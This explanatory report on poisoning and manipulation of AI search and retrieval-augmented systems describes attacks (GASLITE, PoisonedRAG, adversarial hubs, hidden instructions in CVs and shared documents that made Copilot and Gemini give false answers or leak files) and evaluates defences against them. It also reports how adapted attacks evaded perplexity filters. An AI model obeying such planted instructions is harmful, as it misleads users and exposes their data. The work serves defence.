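A study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, supports the data-void explanation. The study, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Euronews (2025) reported that 40% of Grok's answers on Ukraine's military recruitment cited a Russian state source, while questions about war crimes and refugees produced the fewest such citations. Nearly a quarter of queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views produced these sources, compared with just over 10% of neutral ones, according to Mediaconnect's *Talking Points*. A citation doesn't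 mean that the chatbot endorsed the source, and the study counted Russian state media as well as the Pravda sites.

Marc Faddoul of the non-profit AI Forensics suggested to NewsGuard that news articles exposing the Pravda network may have helped it, because they link to its sites and search engines may rank the sites higher as a result. Publishers could avoid this by adding the "nofollow" tag to those links. Faddoul was commenting on an April 2026 audit of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in response to 3 of 20 ordinary prompts and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. NewsGuard called this a sharp increase on earlier audits, but with only 20 prompts, a single answer changes the rate by five percentage points.

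Blocking the Pravda network's sites leaves its material available elsewhere on the web. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on the Russian social network VK. The block was evidently incomplete, because Alyukov and colleagues found in late April that nearly all references to Pravda sites came from Copilot.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the most useful of the four tests because it compared AI tools with ordinary search. Chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though the search engines had an easier test, failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Bing's failed to debunk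 most of them. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context.

### Who is harmed, and how often people check

Shoppers and callers can lose money, and the real company loses a sale or faces an angry customer. Small companies are more exposed because fewer good pages about them compete with the fake ones. Propaganda mainly reaches people who ask detailed questions about poorly covered events. Many of them have probably already seen the claim, for example on social media, and are asking an AI tool whether it is true.

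Many people could come across such answers. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) tested samples of real search queries and found that in most countries with AI search, 55 to 70% of searches returned an AI answer in 2025. About half of people in Britain use AI to search online, according to Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*.

There is little evidence on how often these people check the answers. Digiday repeats a figure of 8% from a study it doesn't name. In Citation Labs' *The Funnel's New Gatekeeper*, a marketing firm watched 48 people choose products with Google's AI Mode, a form of search that works like a chatbot. Of these people, 64% clicked on nothing, and 74% of the shortlists came straight from the AI output. Yet 53% of consumers told Gartner (2025) that they distrust AI search results. These findings are compatible because people can distrust a tool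 and still not bother to check it. None of the figures measures how often people check before they pay someone or call a number, when a mistake does the most harm.

A warning in an answer only helps people who read it. When asked about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Its statement that it could find no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph.

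### Google's spam policy

On 15 May 2026, Google changed the opening of its spam policy to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" in its definition of spam, alongside attempts to manipulate rankings. PPC Land (2026) explains that the change made existing rules explicit and did not add new ones. Google finds violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers, and an offending site may rank lower or disappear from the results.

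Several older parts of the policy already describe the methods in these cases.

| Google's term | What Google forbids | Similar recorded practice |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled content abuse | Producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings | Flooding the web with near-identical articles |
| Expired domain abuse | Buying an old domain and filling it with content of little value in order to rank | Reopening a dead brand site as a fake shop |
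| Hacked content | Placing text or pages on a site without permission | Planting airline numbers on government and university sites |
| Link spam | Placing links mainly to manipulate rankings, including in forum comments | Posting promotional comments that contain links |

A planted recommendation without a link fits none of these categories well. The sentences that worked in the Cornell Tech simulation only had to name a product. Google's rule against publishing on a respected site just to borrow its ranking doesn't cover such a comment either, because it exempts sites designed for user-generated content. The new wording in the introduction does cover it, but Google still has to recognise it.

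Google began rolling out its June 2026 spam update, the second of that year, under this policy. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* points out that Google had not explained how it would detect manipulation of AI answers specifically. A planted comment reads like genuine advice. If Google demotes the whole page, it also hides the honest comments and penalizes a host that may have done nothing wrong, while the spammer can post elsewhere.

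Victims can't easily help with enforcement. Companies have no dashboard that shows when they appear in an AI answer or lose their place to a rival, so they may never learn that anything happened. Honest promoters face uncertainty too, because Google has not said exactly what separates an earned mention from an engineered one. The policy also covers only Google Search, so a page that Google removes can still reach other AI tools through a different index.

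### Other platforms, security guidance and the law

In its guidelines for site owners, Microsoft warns that it may demote or remove sites with text designed to inject instructions into Bing's language models. The warning covers hidden commands but not false statements written for the same purpose. Reddit bans spam and coordinated manipulation, and Google now adds context labels to some Reddit material in its AI summaries, but research tools still retrieve the same few threads. Companies also correct individual answers after they appear. For example, Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR reported to Microsoft.

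The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group whose checklists many developers use, offers more direct guidance for operators of private systems. Its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models includes "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", which covers corpus poisoning, leaks between users who share a vector database, and attempts to reconstruct private text from embeddings. In one example, a job applicant uses white text on a white background to hide an instruction in his CV for the model to recommend him. OWASP advises operators to control access, accept data only from trusted sources, check the corpus for hidden content and log what the system retrieves. This advice suits a company's own files much better than the open web, where nobody can verify every author.

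*TildeOpen LLM* reports that European Union sanctions cover the Pravda network's domains and that the model's developers left those sites out of its training data. This stops a model from learning the articles in training, but a model connected to a search engine that lists them could still retrieve them. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans fake consumer reviews and the buying and selling of them, which would include fake reviews planted for a chatbot to find. The rule doesn't cover every false article or biased list, although general laws on deceptive advertising may.

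### Universal documents in the wild

The scam shops, phone numbers and propaganda articles each concerned a particular brand, company or claim, in text that people could read. None of these cases involved an optimised universal document. Web spammers have little reason to use optimised passages, because these did badly in tests against keyword search and unknown retrievers.

The cases provide much less evidence about private systems. Reporters and auditors can question a public chatbot and follow its links, but they can't search a company's index of support tickets or shared files. An operator who found an optimised passage there might delete it without telling anyone, and one who never looked probably wouldn't know it was there.

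## Detecting injected documents in the index

An operator can start by testing each document on its own. Optimised passages usually read like gibberish, and on some retrievers they have unusually long vectors. Software can check for both without knowing what people ask. Other methods count how many queries a document matches, which measures the danger of a universal document more directly but requires a set of realistic queries.

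### Improbable wording and long vectors

A perplexity filter discards text that a language model predicts badly. For a passage of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 30, the perplexity is 30. Ordinary passages in Qian's tests came close to that, and optimised gibberish scored far higher.

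Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a perplexity filter on the retriever E5, using ten GASLITE passages for each subject. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage, so that the filter removed no genuine text. Without the filter, the GASLITE passages reached the top 10 for 70% of questions on their subject, but the filter removed them. They then adapted the attack in three ways, and all three versions kept most of their success with the filter in place.

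A stricter threshold would catch more of the adapted passages, but it would also discard genuine text with odd wording, such as parts lists and error logs. No threshold helps much against text written by a language model. The Cornell Tech team found that such text lowered the perplexity of forum extracts.

Vector length helps detect injected documents only when the retriever scores by dot product. On Contriever-ms, ten GASLITE passages reached the top 10 for 99.9% of questions on their subject. A filter that discarded any vector longer than the longest genuine one removed these passages too. An attack adapted to evade the filter reached the top 10 for 9.6% of questions. The length filter was much harder to evade than the perplexity filter, although Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that a better-tuned attack could raise the 9.6% figure. The filter would also have a smaller difference to detect on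 a retriever such as Dragon+, where adversarial vectors were only slightly longer than ordinary ones.

### Distance from clean documents

Xian and colleagues created test documents by attaching planted information to medical questions, and found that checking vector length was an unreliable way to detect them. The check caught over 95% of the planted documents on Contriever but fewer than half on two retrievers built for scientific and medical text. Their own detector measures how unusual a document's embedding is compared with a set of clean documents.

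The defender first collects clean documents that match the questions to be protected. From their embeddings he calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. A new document with embedding x gets the score

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a document's embedding is from the mean of the clean documents, giving more weight to differences in directions where clean documents vary little. Suppose each embedding has two numbers that vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.05. A document that differs from the mean by 0.30 in only the first number scores (0.30 ÷ 0.30)² = 1. One that differs by 0.30 in only the second scores (0.30 ÷ 0.05)² = 36, although both are the same Euclidean distance from the mean.

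The detector works because each planted document contained the question, which kept its embedding close to the question's. Genuine passages lie further away. In Contriever, the average angle between a question and its five best passages was about 70 degrees, so a document whose embedding nearly matches the question's stands out among them.

Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the clean documents' scores and report detection rates above 98% across their 225 medical combinations. The detector also caught more than 95% of PoisonedRAG texts. But this threshold flags about one clean document in twenty, which is a lot for a large index. The defender also needs clean documents for every group of questions they want to protect. A page of frequently asked questions might set off the detector because, like the injected documents, it consists of questions followed by other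 text. Nobody adapted the attack to this detector, so its high detection rates are comparable with the other filters' results before attacks were adapted to them.

### Lowering the scores of hubs

Query-bank normalisation leaves every item in the index but changes how the system scores it. The operator collects a bank of typical queries and lists the items that rank at the top for at least one of them. When a user's query puts one of the listed items first, the system rescales the similarity s between the query and each item:

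new score = exp(βs) ÷ (exp(βp₁) + exp(βp₂) + … + exp(βp_K))

Here p₁ to p_K are the item's similarities to the K bank queries that match it best, and β sets the strength of the correction. An item that matches many bank queries has a large denominator, which lowers its ranking.

Suppose β is 10 and K is 3. A hub has a similarity of 0.40 to the user's query and to each of its three bank queries, so its new score is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. The correct photograph has a similarity of 0.35 to the user's query and 0.10 to each of its three bank queries. Its new score is exp(3.5) ÷ (3 × exp(1)), or about 4.1, well above the hub's.

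Zhang and colleagues tested the method on their image hubs in ImageBind. The figures cover all captions for the universal hub, but only the targeted captions for the other two hubs.

| Type of hub | First, no defence | First, with defence | Top 10, no defence | Top 10, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| Word-based | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| Cluster-based | 100% | 95.3% | 100% | 99.0% |

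The defence almost eliminated universal hubs and slightly improved ordinary search. With no adversarial hub present, the share of captions with the correct photograph in first place rose from 48.4% to 49.9%. The defence barely weakened cluster-based hubs, even though the attackers had done nothing to evade it. A bank of general queries contains few on any one subject, so these hubs' denominators stay small. The defence also made them less conspicuous, reducing the share of captions in general for which they ranked first from 8.6% to 0.1%.

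The other problem is the amount of computation. For these tests, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the bank's records after adding each hub, which they consider too much computation for a large service whose collection keeps changing. They think a representative bank might need millions or billions of queries. With a million queries and ten million items, a full recalculation takes ten trillion comparisons. An operator could do this once a night, but a hub uploaded in the morning would work all day because the system would have no record of it yet. With a version that runs over 100 times faster, the universal hub ranked first for 3.3% of captions and reached the top 10 for 45.2%.

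### Cisco's scanner

Instead of adjusting scores, an operator can search the index for hubs and remove them. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe an open-source scanner from Cisco, the networking company. It works in six steps:

1. Assemble test queries. The tests used 10,000 per scan, half of them embeddings of random documents and half the centres of document clusters. An operator can add real queries.
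2. Retrieve 20 results for each query and count how often each document appears, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches.
3. Convert each document's count into a robust z-score, which shows how far it lies above the typical count.
4. Measure how widely the document's hits spread across groups of queries.
5. Change the queries slightly at random and check whether the leading suspects still appear.
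6. Combine these results in a weighted sum and flag the documents with the highest totals.

The robust z-score in the third step uses medians:

robust z = (count − median count) ÷ MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the hit counts from their median. Many versions also multiply it by a constant. Suppose five documents have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 400 hits. The median is 3 and the MAD is 1, so the last document scores 397 (its distance from the median divided by the MAD). An ordinary z-score uses the mean and standard deviation instead. The last document raises these to 82 and 159, so its z-score is only 2.

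For the fourth step, the scanner sorts the queries into C clusters and calculates

spread = −(h₁ log h₁ + h₂ log h₂ + … + h_C log h_C) ÷ log C

where hᵢ is the share of the document's hits that came from cluster i. The result is 0 if all the hits come from one cluster and 1 if they come equally from all of them. Universal hubs scored 0.92 in the tests and hubs aimed at one subject 0.06, so this measure helps only against universal hubs.

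Habler and colleagues planted ten universal hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images. They measured how many hubs the scanner found within an alert budget, the share of the index that a reviewer agrees to inspect. The scanner found nine of the ten hubs in each collection with a budget of 0.2%, or ten items, and all ten with 0.4%. In a collection of 5,005 financial texts, the five highest-scoring items were the five planted hubs.

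These results are good, but the conditions favoured the scanner. The team optimised the hub vectors directly, without having to find an image or text for each one, and a real document would usually match fewer queries. The smaller budget also equalled the number of planted hubs, which a defender wouldn't know. The attack used no knowledge of the scanner, and Habler and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to later work.

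It is unclear how much the fifth step contributes. In this step, the scanner gives a higher suspicion score to documents whose hits persist when the queries change. The paper credits the step with catching a cruder kind of hub that lost up to 68% of its hits after such changes, but by the scanner's rule, those losses should lower the score.

### Checking documents on entry

A periodic scan leaves a new hub active until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma therefore propose an admission gate, which scores each document before the system adds it to the index. The defender keeps a set of M sentinel queries, which are test queries that stand in for what users ask. For each sentinel qⱼ he records τⱼ, the similarity of the result now in k-th place. A new document d gets the score

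h(d) = (number of sentinels for which similarity(d, qⱼ) > τⱼ) ÷ M

This applies the retrieval condition to M queries, so h(d) estimates the share of queries that would return the document. If h(d) exceeds a limit θ, the gate holds the document for review.

Suppose there are five sentinels and θ is 0.5. Someone submits a new guide to kettles, and an attacker submits a universal passage.

| Sentinel query | Threshold | Kettle guide | Universal passage |
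|---|---|---|---|
| Descaling a kettle | 0.82 | **0.90** | 0.76 |
| Renewing a passport | 0.70 | 0.15 | **0.73** |
| Mortgage rates | 0.72 | 0.12 | **0.74** |
| Knee pain after running | 0.68 | 0.18 | **0.71** |
| Roasting a chicken | 0.75 | 0.35 | **0.77** |
| Score h(d) | | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |

The gate admits the guide and holds the universal passage, although the guide has the highest single similarity in the table.

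The real test used 5,571 sentinels, an index of 100,000 documents and a limit of 0.0007, so a document went to review if it would enter the top 10 for about four sentinels. Pathak and Sharma chose this limit to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless documents. They also kept the attackers' sample queries apart from the sentinels, so that the gate could not succeed just because its sentinels matched the attackers' queries.

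At the main setting, the gate caught every adversarial vector, both universal and concept-specific. It caught an average of 91% of text optimised with HotFlip over five runs, with a range of 79% to 100%. Detection also depended on the encoder, and with the large version of E5 the gate caught only 58% of concept-specific vectors.

A concept-specific attacker can try to stay below the limit by matching fewer queries outside the target subject, but this also reduces matches within it. The gate caught 92.5% of the vectors that were retrieved for a quarter of queries on their subject. Its recall dropped to 35.5% only for vectors retrieved for 7% of those queries. The exception was the isolated COVID-19 collection, where an effective document could pass the gate.

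The gate did much better than query-bank normalisation against concept-specific attacks, and the choice of sentinel queries may be one reason. The sentinels included half of the available queries on each topic, so the defender had some for nearly every subject an attacker might choose. An operator with no record of users' questions would have to guess what users ask.

The gate also flagged 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of documents that queries returned most often. It flagged only about 1.2% of random documents and 1.1% of general overviews, so most of the harmless documents it stopped were probably natural hubs. These are often the documents that people most need, so the overall false-positive rate could understate the damage of, for example, holding a popular guide for review for a week. Pathak and Sharma accept that the score can't separate natural hubs from adversarial ones and suggest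 judging these cases by their source.

Computing time is a smaller problem. Each sentinel has a list of its 50 highest similarities, and a new document changes only the lists it enters. Scoring a document and updating the lists took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add it, or about 3%. Computing the embedding took most of the rest. When eight processes added precomputed embeddings at once, the gate took a larger share of the time and cut the number of documents added per second by 29%.

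Similar bookkeeping might also make query-bank normalisation more practical than Zhang and colleagues assumed. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of queries, a bank of a million queries would need about 0.16 seconds per new item.

An attacker can also spread an attack across many documents that each match only a few queries. Each UniC-RAG text had to match only about five questions. Because people ask about thousands of subjects, such a text might not exceed any sentinel's threshold. Pathak and Sharma propose an alarm for when many new documents arrive in one region of the embedding space, but they did not test it against this kind of attack.

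### Whether to scan subject by subject

A hub that dominates the results for questions about mortgages may look ordinary in a count over all questions, so Habler and colleagues recommend repeating the scan with queries on one subject at a time. Their test included ten adversarial hubs aimed at particular subjects and 15 harmless universal hubs. A general scan with a budget of ten alerts found none of the adversarial hubs, because all ten alerts went to harmless ones. When they restricted the queries to the targeted subject, the scanner found every adversarial hub.

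Pathak and Sharma found no benefit from scoring documents separately for each topic. They compared their general gate with a version that flagged documents that stood out in any one topic. In the main comparison, the per-topic version caught no additional effective hubs on any of five encoders. On HotFlip text, it caught 85%, compared with 91% for the general gate. On MiniLM, it wrongly flagged a third of the harmless overviews.

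The results conflict less than they appear to, because a stronger hub can push a weaker one off a list of ten alerts, while a fixed score threshold sends both to review if both exceed it. The adversarial hubs that Cisco's general scan missed still scored higher than 99.5% of other items on average. In a collection of 5,000, that would put about 25 items above a typical missed hub, including the 15 harmless hubs. Reviewing the top 1%, or 50 items, would probably have found most of the adversarial hubs.

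The 100% result also depends on the defender knowing which subject to scan. One of Cisco's test collections had 101 subjects and about 5,000 images. Scanning every subject, with ten alerts for each, would flag up to 1,010 images, or about a fifth of the collection.

Pathak and Sharma attribute their result to anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow cone, where a document that matches one topic well usually matches others too. They expect per-topic scans to help only where a topic is isolated from the rest. In the isolated COVID-19 collection, however, the per-topic gate did worse than the general one because the genuine documents were tightly packed. The evidence favours a general gate for routine use and a per-topic scan when the operator already suspects a problem, for example after a run of odd answers about one product.

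### The cost of false alarms

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but on an index of ten million documents it means

10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 documents to review

If a detector flagged 1% of an index of 10 million documents, reviewers would have 100,000 documents to check. At one minute each, this would take about 1,670 hours, close to a year's work for one person. If attackers had planted 100 documents and the detector caught 91, reviewers would find about one injected document for every 1,100 they opened. Limiting the flagged share to 0.2% would still leave 20,000 documents to review.

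Review is easier to manage when documents arrive gradually. An index that takes in 5,000 documents a day would send about 50 of them to review. The operator still has to deal with the documents that predate the gate, and reviewers may stop reading carefully after hundreds of false alarms.

Habler and colleagues offer some evidence that a higher limit could reduce the load. They scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs, and all of them scored below 10. The planted hubs in their other tests scored 13 to 17. A limit of 10 would therefore have raised no false alarms in this collection, but the hubs' scores came from collections of about 5,000 items and may differ in a larger one.

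The scanner's z-scores may be unreliable in a large collection. If it runs 10,000 queries and retrieves 20 results for each, it gets 200,000 hits in total, so at least 800,000 of a million passages receive none. The median and the MAD are then both zero. Because the z-score divides by the MAD, the scanner must substitute some minimum value, and the scores depend on which value it uses.

### Hybrid search and rerankers

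Some ordinary search features may reduce the risk without flagging any documents. Hybrid search, for example, combines embedding similarity with keyword matching, and universal passages built for embedding retrievers have failed completely against BM25, a keyword-matching method. If a system scales both scores from 0 to 1 and averages them, an optimised passage with 1.0 for embedding similarity and 0 for keywords gets 0.50, while a genuine passage with 0.80 and 0.60 gets 0.70.

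The benefit of hybrid search depends on how the system combines the keyword and embedding results. If it takes the five best results from each, a passage that ranks first by embedding still reaches the language model. Hybrid search also does little against a concept-specific document, which can contain the usual words of its subject. Habler and colleagues point out that a document optimised for one kind of search may not dominate the other, but they did not measure how much hybrid search reduces an attack.

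A reranker reads the query and each candidate together, so a document can't rely on one fixed position in the embedding space. It would probably rank most gibberish low, which could matter a good deal because GASLITE passages often reached the long candidate lists that a reranker receives. However, a reranker runs once for each candidate, which adds computation and delay. It is also a neural network that attackers can target, and Ben-Tov and Sharif cite four earlier studies of attacks on text rerankers. Cisco's scanner can count hits after reranking, which brings its results closer to what users receive, but its tests don't show how many hubs a reranker would remove.

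### Training or choosing a more robust encoder

Adversarial training means training the encoder on attacks until they stop working. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this would work well for retrieval, though they did not test it. Most successes with adversarial training come from small image collections such as CIFAR-10, while retrieval uses larger models and detailed pictures. Resisting attacks also conflicts with telling similar pictures apart, because an encoder must respond to small differences to do so, and attackers exploit that sensitivity. In image classification, a trainer can label an altered cat as a cat, but it is harder to specify which of millions of queries an altered picture should match in retrieval.

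Blurring, compressing or otherwise altering pictures before encoding them takes less computation, but it makes ordinary search less accurate. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this reduced the share of captions for which the correct photograph ranked first by an average of 14.1%. Attackers can also build hubs that partly withstand the changes.

Switching to a different existing encoder may be the easiest way to improve a text system. Ben-Tov and Sharif report both the accuracy of their retrievers and the success of GASLITE against them. They measure accuracy with NDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant passages rank near the top.

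| Retriever | Accuracy on MS MARCO | Single subject, ten passages added | General questions, 100 passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic | 41.8 | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| GTR-T5 | 41.2 | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| mMPNet | 40.7 | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| aMPNet | 39.7 | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| MiniLM | 36.5 | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| Contriever | 20.6 | 100% | 93.6% |

The last two columns give the share of unseen questions with an injected passage in the top 10. An operator who switched from Arctic to aMPNet would lose about two points of accuracy on this collection and cut the attack's success on a single subject by two-thirds, a better trade-off than most of the special defences offer. The attack still succeeded for about a quarter of those questions, though, and a retriever that resists GASLITE may be no better against text written in plain language.

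### Readable pages on the right subject

The hub statistics all detect documents that match more queries, or more varied queries, than a normal document does. A readable page that promotes a bad kettle to people who ask about kettles doesn't do this. Suppose two of the 5,571 sentinels concern kettles. If the page enters the top 10 for both, its score is 2 ÷ 5,571, or 0.00036, about half the gate's limit. An honest kettle guide that matches the same two queries gets the same score.

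Tests on single documents also miss the spam page. Its perplexity and vector length are ordinary, and its embedding lies among those of other kettle pages. Limits strict enough to catch it would also catch the honest kettle guide. A promotional comment on an old forum thread is even harder to detect, because the thread may have matched many questions on its subject before the spammer added the comment.

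A hub scanner might also have missed two demonstrated attacks that Habler and colleagues cite as evidence of the danger. The security company Zenity Labs used one crafted document to make Microsoft 365 Copilot give false answers. Noma Security used a shared Google document with hidden instructions to make Google's Gemini search leak private emails and files. As described, both attacks depended on the text the model read in the document, and neither needed a document that matched thousands of unrelated queries.

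To stop such pages, an operator has to consider who wrote them and whether their claims are true. Judging by source alone can exclude harmless documents. Pathak and Sharma calculated that an operator who rejects every document from an untrusted source must already trust the sources of at least 99% of harmless documents to wrongly reject no more than 1% of them. A company might meet that condition for its own manuals, but is unlikely to for customer reviews or support tickets.

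## Limiting the harm after retrieval

A well-written spam page on the right subject can pass every check on the index. Operators can therefore assume that some retrieved documents are bad and limit how much any of them can change the answer.

### A vote among passages

A standard RAG system gives the language model all the retrieved passages at once, so one planted passage can change how the model treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each passage separately and the software then combines the answers. On a multiple-choice question, each answer counts as one vote.

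Suppose the system retrieves k passages and the attacker has planted k′ of them. The planted passages push out the k′ lowest-ranked clean ones, so k − k′ clean passages still vote. Their favourite answer is certain to win if

votes for the favourite − votes for the runner-up > k′

where both counts include only the clean passages. At worst, all k′ planted passages vote for the runner-up, which isn't enough for it to catch up. This is true whatever the planted text contains, so the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

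The table assumes that a system retrieves ten passages and that no clean passage supports a wrong answer. It compares a well-covered question, where every clean passage contains the right answer, with a thinly covered one, where only the clean passages originally ranked 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 contain it and the rest contain nothing useful.

| Planted passages | Clean passages left | Right votes, well-covered question | Guaranteed? | Right votes, thinly covered question | Guaranteed? |
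|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Yes | 3 | No |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | No | 2 | No |

With six planted passages, the attack can succeed even if every clean passage is right. With four, the result depends on how many clean passages contain the answer.

A simple vote doesn't work for free text, because "citric acid" and "use citric acid" are different strings. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each response, counts each keyword once per response, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages. In the tests with short answers, a keyword had to appear in at least

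min(0.2 × n, 3)

responses, where n is the number of responses that gave an answer. If all ten did, a keyword needs two responses, so one planted passage can't get a false keyword through on its own. If only five did, one response is enough. Another version of RobustRAG works word by word, adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token after reading each passage.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions each from Natural Questions and RealtimeQA, using ten Google results per question and two small open models. Against any attack that plants one passage, they could guarantee correct answers for 26 to 36% of the Natural Questions set and 31 to 38% of the RealtimeQA set, or about 70% when the RealtimeQA questions were multiple choice. In tests with two published attacks, RobustRAG reduced how often the models gave the attacker's answer from between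 37 and 97% to between 3 and 15%.

Without an attack, the defence usually changed accuracy on short answers by only a few points. The largest loss was 7 points, and putting the passages in groups of three removed it but weakened the guarantee. Scores fell more on long answers. Biographies written by Mistral 7B scored 78.4 out of 100 without the defence and 63.4 to 71.2 with it. The defence also made answers take 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

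### Where the vote fails

RobustRAG works well against a single universal document. The document takes one of the ten places, and for most questions the other nine passages are about the subject of the question. If the document contains an instruction to recommend a product, that instruction can affect only one of the ten responses.

RobustRAG weakens as planted text makes up more of the results. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee nothing once five of the ten passages were planted. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, tested RobustRAG with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. The system gave the attacker's answer 27% of the time when a fifth of the results were planted and 83% of the time when all of them were.

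RobustRAG also can't help when no clean source exists. If someone asks about an invented brand, nine of the retrieved passages may contain nothing useful and the tenth may be the spammer's page, so the system bases its answer on that page.

Zhou and colleagues also found a much larger loss of accuracy on clean questions than Xiang and colleagues had. With GPT-4o, RobustRAG cut accuracy from 76% to 45% on Natural Questions and from 82% to 54% on HotpotQA. This is probably in part because Google Search often finds several pages with the same answer, while standard test collections may have only one correct passage per question, and a lone correct passage can be outvoted too. HotpotQA is harder still because its questions require combining passages, which RobustRAG processes separately. Zhou and colleagues also found that RobustRAG made the system 11 to 12 times slower, probably because they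 ran its 11 model calls one after another.

### Removing passages that resemble each other

An attacker who plants several texts for one question often produces near-copies. TrustRAG, the defence that Zhou and colleagues propose, looks for them among the retrieved passages and then asks the language model to check what is left:

1. Use k-means to divide the passages into two groups by embedding, and discard a suspiciously tight group. A word-overlap check protects groups that contain one planted text among clean ones.
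2. Ask the model to write down what it already knows about the question.
3. Have the model compare this with the remaining passages and drop those that conflict or seem irrelevant.
4. Let the model choose the more reliable source, its own knowledge or the passages, and answer from it.

With GPT-4o and one PoisonedRAG text per question, TrustRAG cut the attack success rate from 39% to 4% on Natural Questions, from 48% to 6% on HotpotQA and from 24% to 8% on MS MARCO. It needed three model calls and about twice the usual time.

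The grouping step does little against a single planted document, which has no near-copies to group with. When Zhou and colleagues used this step alone on Llama 3.1 8B, the answer rate with one planted document was 50%, compared with 73% without a defence. It fell to between 2 and 19% with two or more planted documents per five results. Nearly all the protection against a single universal document therefore comes from the model's own knowledge.

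The model's own knowledge also explains why TrustRAG raised GPT-4o's accuracy on clean Natural Questions from 76% to 84%. GPT-4o scored 76% with no retrieval at all, so it already knew most of the answers. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, where a model without retrieval answered only 3% of questions correctly. Ordinary RAG reached 29%, but adding TrustRAG cut this to 6% because it discarded 91% of the retrieved documents, even though nobody had attacked the system. Companies usually add retrieval to supply this kind of information, which the model never learned. The paper's own attack still had an answer rate of 23% on NeoQA and 29% on HotpotQA with TrustRAG switched on.

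Later filters use variations of the same idea. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) groups documents with k-means and removes those too close to the centre of their group, which may include legitimate pages that are typical of their subject. It also filters by meaning and resolves any remaining conflicts before the model answers. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes ReliabilityRAG, which uses a language-inference model to find contradictions between passages and keeps a set that contains none. If most of the retrieved passages repeat the same falsehood, the largest such set may be the planted one.

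### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compared seven defences in their 2025 benchmark, using GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages. The table shows answer rates on Natural Questions. AstuteRAG, like TrustRAG, compares the retrieved passages with a document the model writes from memory, but it has no grouping step.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, rewritten version | Instruction to give a false answer | Instruction to refuse | Accuracy when the attack failed |
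|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 94% | 85% | 99% |
| Paraphrasing the question | 62% | 83% | 93% | 88% | 69% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 94% | 85% | 96% |
| Vector-length filter | 61% | 89% | 94% | 85% | 96% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 41% | 7% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 42% | 8% | 95% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 28% | 53% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 82% |

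The last column comes from the Phantom attack, which placed no planted text in the undefended system's results, so it gives a rough idea of how much each defence worsens performance on clean questions. Zhang and colleagues chose questions that the undefended system did not refuse, which makes the defences look somewhat worse by comparison.

TrustRAG stopped nearly all the attacks but lost 17 points of accuracy in the Phantom test. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG lost little accuracy and worked well against planted refusals, but more than half of the answers were still false under the PoisonedRAG attack. Filtering by perplexity had almost no effect because most of these attacks use readable text. Filtering by vector length also had almost no effect because the retriever used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

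A defense can stop a system from giving the attacker's answer without ensuring that it gives the correct one. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, a system with TrustRAG answered 68% of questions correctly, compared with 82% for an undefended system that wasn't under attack.

### Tests with fewer giveaways

Many filters may have performed well because of careless test data. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences. In at least eight, the planted texts contained the exact question, as PoisonedRAG texts do. In five others, unusual length or repetition made the planted texts identifiable. Twelve evaluations reported no false-positive rate for the setting an operator would use.

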